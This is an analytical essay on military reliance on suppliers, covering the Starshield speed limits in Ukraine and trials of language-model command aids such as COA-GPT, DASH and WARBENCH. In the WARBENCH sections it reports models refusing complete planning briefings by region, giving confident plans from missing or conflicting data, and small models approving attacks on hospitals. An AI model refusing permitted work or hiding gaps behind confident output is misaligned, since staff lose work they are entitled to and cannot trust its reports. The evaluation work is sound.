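Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield terminals began losing their connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. Meduza (2026) reports that several operations failed, and that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites figures from the Ukrainian analysis group Oko Hora showing that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71 per cent below the previous month's average. The drop on a single day could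 have other causes, but Kuragina also quotes a commander whose unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Full speed returned on 24 October.

The speed limit came back on 10 November, according to drone units quoted in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine* reports that a Ukrainian official told Axios every mission failed on the third day. That cannot have been true of all units for long, because a Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his drones had since disabled an armoured vehicle while flying slowly. Two military sources said in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* that by 27 November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Some strike missions there had suffered very heavy losses, and commanders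 had cancelled others. On 2 December the Ukrainian foreign minister said speed limits were still in force.

Many of these drones normally fly at about 320 kilometres an hour, so halving their speed doubles their time over enemy territory. Suppose that 80 per cent would survive the trip at full speed. If the risk in each minute stays the same, only 64 per cent survive at half speed (0.8²), and a unit must launch a quarter more drones to get the same number through. The actual increase is probably larger, because a slow drone is also easier to hit.

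The limit is a harder problem for interceptor drones, because at 160 kilometres an hour they cannot catch a jet-powered attacker, however many take off. President Zelensky said that some Russian strikes had got through for this reason. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) points out that much else kept working. The limit barely affected ground units with stationary terminals, and short-range attack drones use ordinary radio.

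Nobody has accepted responsibility for the October limits on Starshield for Ukraine. Two U.S. officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. They did not say who gave it, and a senior U.S. official said President Trump had made no such request. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. The Wall Street Journal reported instead that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, ordered the limits. Musk said the U.S. government controls Starshield, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said its speed was Musk's decision. SpaceX told Axios in November that nothing had changed.

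The Ukrainian case shows little sign of paralysis. Units kept testing how fast they could fly and adjusted their tactics, and cancelling a mission that would waste drones is a decision too. The speed limit was erratic, though. Connections sometimes held at 200 kilometres an hour and sometimes failed at low speeds, which made planning harder. One pilot said, "We don't really know what to expect."

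The limit gave people outside the Ukrainian chain of command a say in where Ukraine could use its drones effectively. It did not move decisions up to higher Ukrainian headquarters. There was a precedent in September 2022, when Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian advance, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. Ukrainian sources told Reuters that an attempt to surround a Russian position failed as a result, though SpaceX called the report inaccurate. When a general interferes too much, a captain can at least complain, and both answer to the same government. Ukrainian officials, by contrast, spent two days in October telephoning Washington to find out whose decision it was.

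As with the Russians in February, the clearest failure was dependence on SpaceX. Ukraine's dependence affected only fast drones that needed a satellite link, but it is hard to escape because many of those drones are built for SpaceX's service, and changing them often means sending them back to the manufacturer. Relaying signals from drone to drone requires expensive equipment and delays the video. The Israeli satellite service HiSKY needs specialists present, so it suits only the most valuable missions. One Ukrainian company has designed a strike drone with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour, just under the limit, but it still relies on Starshield. At that speed, it would have lost its connection on 15 October, when the limit dropped to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour.

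## How a language-model command aid works and what trials have shown

A command aid that runs on a supplier's computers needs a communications link, as Ukraine's fast drones do. It also needs up-to-date information, computing power and someone who can tell whether its answer makes sense. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning aid from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory that is useful to study because the paper includes the system's instructions as well as its results. The system is an early design that used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 from late 2023. Those models are long out of date, so its scores matter less than how it works and how the researchers tested it.

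### From a prompt to a plan

The test was Operation TigerClaw, an attack simulated in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Army researchers had altered the speed, range and strength of the game's units to resemble real ones. A task force of 16 units, more than half of them tanks, had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

A language model works from a prompt, the text (and sometimes images) that comes with each request. Goecks and Waytowich gave GPT-4 its instructions for the task through the prompt, without retraining it. The prompt began with an instruction to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit one order. An order could be to move to a point on the map, attacking anything met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Next came five sentences of military doctrine, which named the forms of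 manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks. Any other military knowledge had to come from GPT-4's original training.

The prompt then gave the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and exact position. In some runs the researchers added a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The list is the least realistic part of the experiment because it came straight from the game, so it was complete and correct. At Objective Peach in 2003, by contrast, Marcone could not find anyone to tell him what was defending his bridge.

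GPT-4 returned a plan within seconds, with a name, a short explanation of the strategy and an order for each unit. Other software drew the plan as arrows on a map for the commander and translated the orders into game commands. The commander could then type a correction and get a revised plan. Reaching a final version took a few minutes.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same two corrections for every plan. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second sent only the scout to one of the bridges and split all the remaining units except the aviation into two groups, which were to advance on the enemy's two artillery units. By the second round, a person had therefore decided what all 16 units should do, and GPT-4 had only to divide 13 of them into two groups and write out the orders. This is good evidence that the model could follow a commander's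 instructions, but much weaker evidence that it could plan.

### The results in the game

The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of the same plan give similar results, and the 50 runs for each version are closer to five independent samples than to 50.

The researchers compared COA-GPT with earlier programs that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The best of these had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT had no such training, yet its average score was higher than theirs when it used text alone and received no human corrections. Adding the satellite image lowered its score to about the level of the earlier programs. Human corrections then raised the scores of both versions of COA-GPT and made them more consistent.

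The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent less than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The expert played with a mouse and keyboard instead of writing a plan, and could redirect units throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT's units followed their first order to the end. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model's plans compare with a human staff's, or how much time it would save them.

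COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the single order explains COA-GPT's losses, since a unit driving into trouble could not turn back. That is plausible, but the scoring also did little to discourage losses. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating across a bridge. Destroying 12 enemy units for the loss of 4 therefore scores the same as destroying 16 for the loss of 8, though a commander might well not see those results as equal. Under the rules the researchers list, taking the objective also earns no points.

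The enemy was also easy to plan against. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired at whatever came within range, and its aviation flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulations to include an enemy commander with intentions and a strategy.

### What the aid depends on

COA-GPT needed four things from outside, and a headquarters in the field would find all of them harder to get.

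| What the aid needs | Where it came from in the experiment | Where a headquarters would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Current data | The game's own list of every unit | Drones, patrols and staff reports, which may be late, incomplete or wrong |
| Computing power | OpenAI's data centres | A supplier's or the military's data centre, or a smaller model on equipment the unit carries |
| A link | An ordinary internet connection | Radio and satellite links that an enemy can jam |
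| A person able to check the plan | Researchers who knew the scenario | An officer who knows the ground and has the time |

An edge model, which runs on the unit's own equipment, does not need a link to a data centre, but the aid still needs a way to receive new reports. Staff know at once when the link to the model goes down, but an outdated list of units is harder to notice. If the list is three hours old, the aid still produces a well-written plan, and only someone who knows that the enemy has moved can tell that something is wrong.

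Access to the model also depends on a contract. The American military has used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, but early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety rules. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that Anthropic objected to its models being used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose".

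### The Air Force's DASH trials

The most widely quoted figures on machine planning come from U.S. Air Force trials held in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second and third trials, six companies and one military team had about two weeks to build software for a single part of battle management. The Air Force then compared the software's output with the work of military operators.

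The second trial, in July, dealt with matching weapons to targets. According to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each of one company's solutions to a single problem would need five hours. The department also says that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, 90 of those 300 solutions would be invalid.

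Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the trials, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one kind of mistake, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He thought a two-week trial had left too little time to build in checks.

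The third trial, in September, required whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reported for the Air Force that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

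The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. War on the Rocks explains viability as essentially whether a plan could work within operational limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. This test is useful for ruling out unworkable plans, but a plan can pass it and still be bad, for example if it sends a bomber with plenty of fuel along the route the enemy expects. Henley does not give the number of plans or the scoring rules, so it is hard to know how precise the two percentages are.

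They also compare the best tool with typical people. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores in the third trial, and the best of several tools will look better than an average one even if much of the difference is luck. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real data are classified, everybody used unclassified approximations, which were unfamiliar to the operators. Both sides received about 20 pages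 of briefing documents, parts of which people forgot or misremembered under pressure, while the best software made no such errors.

But before the best software read those pages, the company behind it had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. A staff in a war would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed, and the "under a minute" figure excludes the time it takes. The simulation did not include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. That makes it hard to tell whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described.

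Generating courses of action faster also saves less time overall than the headline result suggests. In the Air Force's scheme, it is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes. Cutting one step to a minute would reduce the total to 229, a saving of 7 per cent. The real steps surely differ in length, and the Air Force may automate others, but a headquarters that speeds up only this one will still spend most of its planning time on the others.

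It is also unclear whether the best tool was a language model. The official accounts refer to AI, algorithms and "microservices", which are small programs that plug into a larger system, and the Air Force did not identify the companies. Ohlund mentioned language models only as a risk. His team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but he remained wary of models that had not been trained on military jargon. Some teams may well have used language models, but conventional software can also work out fuel, routes and timings. The 97 per cent is therefore better evidence for machine planning in general than for language-model command aids.

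Participants still found the tools useful. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### The Army War College's trials

Researchers at the U.S. Army War College, which educates senior officers, tested Scale AI's language-model system, Donovan, in a week-long classified war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, reported that Donovan could not do some essential parts of planning. When officers asked for movement times, it gave a plausible answer instead of calculating one. It also reasoned poorly about geography and could not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory.

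A hypothetical march shows why guessing is dangerous. A column of 120 vehicles, 100 metres apart, has to travel 150 kilometres at 25 kilometres an hour. The first vehicle arrives after six hours, but the column is about 12 kilometres long, so the last one arrives nearly half an hour later. A model that predicts likely text may well answer "about six hours", which is plausible but correct only for the first vehicle. If the staff then tell another unit to use the same road after six hours, the two columns will meet.

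A fairly simple remedy for this weakness is to connect the model to software that does the arithmetic. Wilcox and Pfaff say that anyone who wants movement tables needs an assistant that performs the calculations. But the programme that paid for the Donovan licences could not pay for further development, so the problems remained.

The Army's Command and General Staff College worked around some of the same weaknesses by extensively preparing its own planning aid for a scenario the faculty already knew. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a war game there in November 2025 and concludes that the aid helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. The faculty had loaded the aid with the full scenario, the relevant doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of probabilities for missile engagements, so that it could look up figures it might otherwise have invented. They also gave it a map divided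 into lettered and numbered squares to compensate for its poor spatial reasoning.

Colonel Ryan Bell told Breaking Defense that each staff section in his Army brigade had its own bot, based on a language model trained on doctrine, and that the bots were useful. But the brigade did not use them to develop courses of action because, he said, such models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

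The War College ran two more trials with Donovan in July 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, then about a year old. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about the Pacific in which one team asked Donovan for a plan at the first opportunity. The plan looked sound, and the team took half an hour of play to notice that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one member defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay". This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

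In the other trial, students worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. None of them considered Taiwan, and nothing Donovan produced pointed them towards it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot come up with a possibility that nobody has mentioned. This seems too strong a conclusion from one exercise, especially as the students had missed Taiwan too. The exercise does show that a model asked for a second opinion may miss the same things as the people who wrote the question. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential".

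Newer models have done better at the same college, though on a different kind of test. In February and March 2026, eight faculty members gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the oral examination that students take after their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that all four passed without having seen the course materials, and that Claude earned the highest average grade. Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students. However, there were only eight examiners, and they knew they were questioning machines.

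The models also made mistakes that could matter in a headquarters. ChatGPT described an outdated purchasing system as current and made up a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused an Army concept with a joint one, and its answers got worse as the examination went on. A more basic limitation is that an oral examination tests whether a candidate can discuss strategy. Boyce and colleagues accept that it does not reproduce the judgement that command requires, and a model could pass it and still get a march table wrong. The 2025 trials are therefore out of date as a guide to how well current models discuss strategy, but the examination doesn't show whether current models can calculate and read a map.

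A feasible plan can also be illegal, and neither the DASH viability score nor COA-GPT's points would show this. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as countries in 90 simulated crises. All three models chose some civilian targets, but Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. These were ordinary commercial models with no staff or lawyer to stop them, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

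### What American forces use in 2026

The most widely used system, GenAI.mil, is meant for office work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and it had more than a million users within two months, according to Fox Business' *War Department to partner with OpenAI to integrate ChatGPT into GenAI.mil*. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government. By then more than 1.7 million of the department's 3 million or so people had used the platform, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A year earlier, a senior official had said that fewer than 50,000 used any form of AI in their jobs. The 1.7 million includes everyone who has ever used GenAI.mil, even those who tried it once and stopped.

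GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend its models for combat. Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the intended uses of ChatGPT Mil, including reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements.

Planning appears in that list because office work and command are hard to separate. The department told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. It said the job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That would be at least four times as fast, but the department was promoting its own platform, and its claim covers the time taken to write the order, not the order's quality. A mistake in an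 exercise order is also less dangerous than one in a battle order, although staff learn the same habits from writing both.

Systems built for operational planning are at an earlier stage. Drinkall's survey of American contracts includes Thunderforge, a project that Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril began in 2025 to draft plans and test courses of action for the Indo-Pacific and European commands. The Army was still testing AI prototypes for its new command network, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Scale AI, which has an interest in selling such tools, concedes in its paper on AI in war games that the pilots so far have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing.

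The Department of War launched Agent Network, which covers both planning and targeting, on 25 June 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it, working with regional commands that include the Pacific and Southern, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network uses software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, writes that they continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. People keep the authority to decide on targets.

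The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called Agent Network "warfighting AI at operational scale" in MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. But at launch it still had to go through testing and operational evaluation, so his phrase is better read as an aim than as a description of what commanders had.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is further along. It combines data from many sensors to detect threats and helps commands choose targets and coordinate operations. Drinkall lists a May 2024 contract to extend it across the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. He classes its use of language models as "inferred" because it does not appear in the contract records. Maven may therefore be the most important of these systems for targeting even if it is not mainly a language-model aid, since finding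 a vehicle in an image is a different task from writing a plan to attack it.

The Pentagon has also arranged to bring more commercial models onto its classified networks, where commanders plan real operations. In May 2026 it announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several other companies. Officials said the models would help combine data and support decisions in "complex operational environments", but did not explain in detail how commanders would use them.

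## What happens when a command aid loses its data, its link or its model

A headquarters can lose the reports that feed a language-model aid, its connection to the aid, or permission to use the model. Missing reports are the hardest loss to notice, because the aid usually still produces a plan.

### Why a plan still comes out

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer ends. This works on any text, even if information is missing. If someone deletes the line giving a river's depth, the model can still write a paragraph about crossing the river, probably a typical one. A program that calculates march times, by contrast, stops with an error if nobody has entered a speed.

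Training can also make a model more likely to offer a finished plan instead of asking for more facts. Suppliers tune their models on examples of helpful answers, and a finished plan usually looks more helpful than a question.

A staff officer also knows things that nobody has written down. Suppose the battalion near the bridge sent a patrol to look for mines on the approach road, and the patrol has not reported. The officer remembers the patrol and wonders why it is silent. The model has only its prompt, which is the same whether nobody sent a patrol or the patrol was ambushed. It can take the missing report into account only if somebody adds "mine report overdue" to the prompt.

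When data is missing, a human staff may decide too slowly, while a command aid may produce outputs with too much confidence. The second problem can be harder to notice, because everyone waiting for an order can see that it is late.

### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, is the most direct test of this problem. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and asked nine language models for a detailed course of action in each one.

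One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels hold a six-storey building that overlooks the government's supply road and shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. The government has about 400 infantry, four tanks with 18 main gun rounds between them, and helicopters at the airport. A dust storm has cut visibility to less than 1.5 kilometres.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the complete briefing, but its confident plan, with three timed phases, contained several mistakes. Government troops would broadcast a fake rebel message saying that helicopters were about to attack, and tanks and infantry would advance during the confusion. But the storm has grounded the helicopters, as stated in the plan itself, and Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know this too. The plan also turns 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams that would shoot at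 fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which could set off explosions beside the hospital. The other 150 infantrymen would go up the road behind the tanks, leaving nobody to hold the palace.

A plan can earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. The researchers convert this tactical score out of ten to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 0.84.

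Li and colleagues deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences in each briefing to imitate the confusion of war. Claude's score barely changed at first, then fell sharply. The researchers describe the drop between 40 and 60 per cent deletion as a collapse in the model's ability to combine information.

The loss of facts alone could explain the drop nearly as well. Suppose each point in the score depends on a fact that appears in two sentences, and the model loses the point only if both are deleted. Deleting 60 per cent of the sentences at random removes both in 36 per cent of cases (0.6²). A score of 0.84 would then fall to 0.54, even if the model reasoned about the remaining text as well as before.

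| Sentences deleted | Claude Opus 4.6's score | Score expected if each point needs either of two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20 per cent | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 40 per cent | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 60 per cent | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Because of this match, the curve alone cannot show that the model's reasoning broke down, though it does not prove that the reasoning held up either. A human staff working from the same damaged briefing would also lose points, since nobody can pick out a target whose only mention is missing. WARBENCH has no human comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have lost more or less.

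What the models wrote is better evidence of overconfidence. When more than 40 per cent of the briefing was missing, they did not reliably become cautious or ask for clarification. If the briefing still included troop numbers but not the terrain or the location of civilians, they often reduced the problem to comparing numbers. Li and colleagues do not say how often this happened. The instructions may also have encouraged it, because in the published sample prompt the model "must draft" a detailed course of action, and asking a question earns no points in the scoring.

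The models performed worse with conflicting reports than with missing ones. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Claude scored 0.48, compared with 0.74 when they deleted 40 per cent of the sentences. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, fell from 0.17 to 0.06. The models tended to choose one version arbitrarily and ignore the conflict. But if a false report replaced the only true one, neither a model nor a person would have had anything to compare it with.

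The difference between 0.48 and 0.74 suggests removing disputed reports from the prompt until somebody has checked them. If staff could identify every disputed item and leave out both versions, the aid would have missing information instead of contradictory information. But an enemy who knew about this precaution could suppress a true report by sending a false one that contradicted it.

The scoring may also be unreliable. Three of the nine language models tested, including Claude, also judged the answers, using checklists. Favouritism could have affected the ranking, but it is unlikely to explain Claude's fall from 0.84 to 0.52, because the same judges scored both sets of answers. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and Claude's verdicts agreed with the humans' on 25. However, they report figures from this comparison only for breaches of the law of war,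 not for the tactical scores, and they describe the people who designed the checklists as experts in military law.

### Thinking without deciding

Language models can also stall, and the most likely to do so are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron et al., 2025) studied about 4,000 attempts by models to solve software problems, in which the models could either think further or try something and look at the result. Some kept planning when a quick test would have settled the matter, which the paper calls "analysis paralysis". Others took several actions without waiting for the results, or gave up because they predicted failure.

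Attempts with more overthinking succeeded less often, though harder problems might cause both the overthinking and the failures. The study is still a useful warning for any headquarters whose aid can request new data, because the aid might keep predicting what a drone would see instead of requesting another pass.

Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, studied a problem closer to an incomplete briefing. They took questions, many of them mathematical, and removed a fact needed for the answer. Reasoning models wrote far longer responses to these unanswerable questions than to normal ones, even though they often noticed early that something was missing. Models without reasoning training more often said briefly that they could not answer.

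Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved military planning. Five of the models in WARBENCH could reason at length. When this feature was switched on, their tactical scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 and the rate at which their plans complied with the law of war rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The models had complete briefings in these tests, so the results do not show whether extra reasoning helps or hurts when a briefing is incomplete.

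A time limit would prevent the worst delays. After a minute, for example, the aid could return its best plan with a list of the facts it assumed. This is similar to the rule of waiting two hours for headquarters before acting, and someone has to set the limit in advance for the same reason.

### When the aid should hand the problem back

The obvious remedy for confident errors is an aid that flags when it has too little information. An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose a headquarters asks the aid for 100 plans. For 70 of them the briefing is complete, and 90 per cent of the plans are sound. For the other 30 the briefing lacks something important, and only 40 per cent are sound. A sound plan scores 1 point, and an unsound one loses 3 points because the staff use it unchecked. Planning by hand is slower and scores 0.2 points per plan.

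| How the aid behaves | Total for 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Always returns a plan | 0 |
| Hands back 10 per cent of requests at random | 2 |
| Hands back everything, so the staff plan by hand | 20 |
| Hands back 80 per cent of incomplete requests and, by mistake, 20 per cent of complete ones | 33 |
| Hands back every incomplete request and no others | 48 |

In this example, an aid that always answers is worse than no aid, even though three quarters of its plans are sound. An aid that recognises incomplete briefings fairly well is worth having despite its false alarms. But handing requests back at random achieves almost nothing, and current models sometimes refuse for reasons that have little to do with missing information.

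In WARBENCH, GPT-5.4 Pro refused to plan in about 18 per cent of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10 per cent and Claude in 8 per cent, although the briefings were complete. All three refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. None of the nine models refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence. Li and colleagues attribute this to suppliers' rules about sensitive subjects. A headquarters could therefore lose its aid because of the region it is operating in, even when its data and link are working.

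The refusals also raise a doubt about the test, because they suggest that the models, or the filters around them, recognised the conflicts even though the scenarios named no countries. The models may also have memorised something about how the battles turned out. The researchers discarded scenarios that models could recite, but they could run their more sensitive check for memorised text only on models whose inner workings are public.

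An aid could state its confidence instead of refusing. This helps only if the confidence is accurate, so that about 70 per cent of the plans labelled "70 per cent sure" turn out to be sound. Staff could test this by deleting sentences from old briefings, as Li and colleagues did. If Claude's stated confidence stayed the same while its score fell from 0.84 to 0.52, the label would be useless. WARBENCH did not record stated confidence, but it recommends that military buyers demand models that handle uncertainty better.

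Ordinary software could do some of this work more dependably. Before sending a request to the model, a program could check that the prompt includes the time of the last enemy sighting, the state of each bridge and the location of every hospital. If an entry is blank or three hours old, the program could stop the request or put a warning at the top of the plan. It would catch the missing mine report if someone had put mine reports on the checklist, but it would miss a false report with a recent timestamp.

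### A distant model or a local one

When jamming cuts the link to a supplier's data centre, a unit with an edge model can keep working, but the model may not be good enough to be worth using. WARBENCH gives one of the few direct comparisons of edge and data-centre models. It ran six large models in data centres and three small ones on a gaming laptop.

| Model | Where it ran | Tactical score | Occasions on which it respected the law of war |
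|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Data centre | 0.84 | 92.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Data centre | 0.79 | 88.5 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Data centre | 0.77 | 85.0 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Data centre | 0.71 | 82.2 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Data centre | 0.69 | 79.0 per cent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Data centre | 0.65 | 75.6 per cent |
| Phi-3 Mini | Laptop | 0.22 | 35.0 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Laptop | 0.19 | 38.5 per cent |
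| Llama-3.2-3B | Laptop | 0.17 | 31.0 per cent |

The small models performed poorly even with complete information and no enemy interference. They often approved attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Two of the three models date from 2024, but the newer Qwen3.5-4B did no better on tactics than Phi-3 Mini.

The researchers also compressed the small models by quantisation, which stores each of a model's internal numbers less precisely. Cutting the storage from 16 bits per number to 4 reduced Phi-3 Mini's score from 0.22 to 0.12. Its plans complied with the law of war 12 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Compression did proportionally more damage to legal compliance than to tactics, so a buyer who tested only a compressed model's tactics would miss most of the harm.

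The three models that Li and colleagues ran on the laptop would have fitted without compression. A model with four billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the laptop's graphics chip had 16 gigabytes of memory. Engineers usually compress models so that larger ones fit in the same memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 24 billion parameters would need about 12 gigabytes. Such a model might outperform all three, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

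They also judged speed by a five-second limit, which almost every uncompressed answer missed. That limit makes sense for shooting down a missile but matters much less for planning an attack, where an answer in 30 seconds is far quicker than the 16 minutes that operators in the Air Force's trials took to produce three courses of action. Electricity isn't a serious obstacle either. The laptop's graphics chip draws about 150 watts, so a 30-second answer uses 1.25 watt-hours, and a 200 watt-hour battery could power the chip for about 160 answers.

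A larger local model is a more promising compromise. Compressed to 4 bits each, the 397 billion parameters of Qwen3.5-397B would take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A vehicle with a generator could carry and power those chips. Larger models usually tolerate compression better than small ones, but Li and colleagues did not compress any of the large models, so the compressed model may score lower than 0.69.

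If a cut link leaves the headquarters without a plan, Claude's average score is 0.84 multiplied by the share of time the link works. The local Qwen model, at 0.69, would do better if the link worked less than about 82 per cent of the time, and on the earlier assumptions a chain of seven links works only 70 per cent of the time. Phi-3 Mini would beat Claude only if the link worked less than 26 per cent of the time, and a plan that scores 2.2 out of ten may well be worse than none. Small edge models might still be useful for simpler tasks that WARBENCH did not test, such as translating a captured document or turning a radio message into a standard report.

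An American headquarters would have a further difficulty with this compromise, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to trust the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, with its plans. The third large open model in the test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.65.

Jamming that cuts the link to a data centre will often also stop reports from higher headquarters and neighbouring units. A local aid would still receive whatever its own unit's drones and patrols could send, but it would have less information about everyone else. It might lose 40 per cent of its briefing just as it took over from a better model. Evaluators should therefore test edge models on incomplete briefings as well as complete ones.

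An enemy who captures a machine that runs the model locally may get the model along with the unit's plans and reports. Using a distant model keeps that machine away from the front, but every request needs a radio or satellite transmission that an enemy may detect.

Countries that depend on foreign suppliers have a further reason to host models themselves. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) suggest that Brazil's armed forces could run open models on their own institutions' computers, with a person required to approve any recommendation that affected weapons or operations. The proposed tests cover speed, accuracy, security against malicious instructions and the burden on the people approving recommendations, but not the loss of the communications link. A jammed unit in the Amazon would be unable to reach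 a national data centre, even though hosting models there would protect Brazil from a foreign supplier's decisions.

### What it took to replace Claude

An army can also lose a model through a dispute over its terms of use. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows how long it can take to replace a model that staff already use, although in this case the Pentagon itself ended the arrangement.

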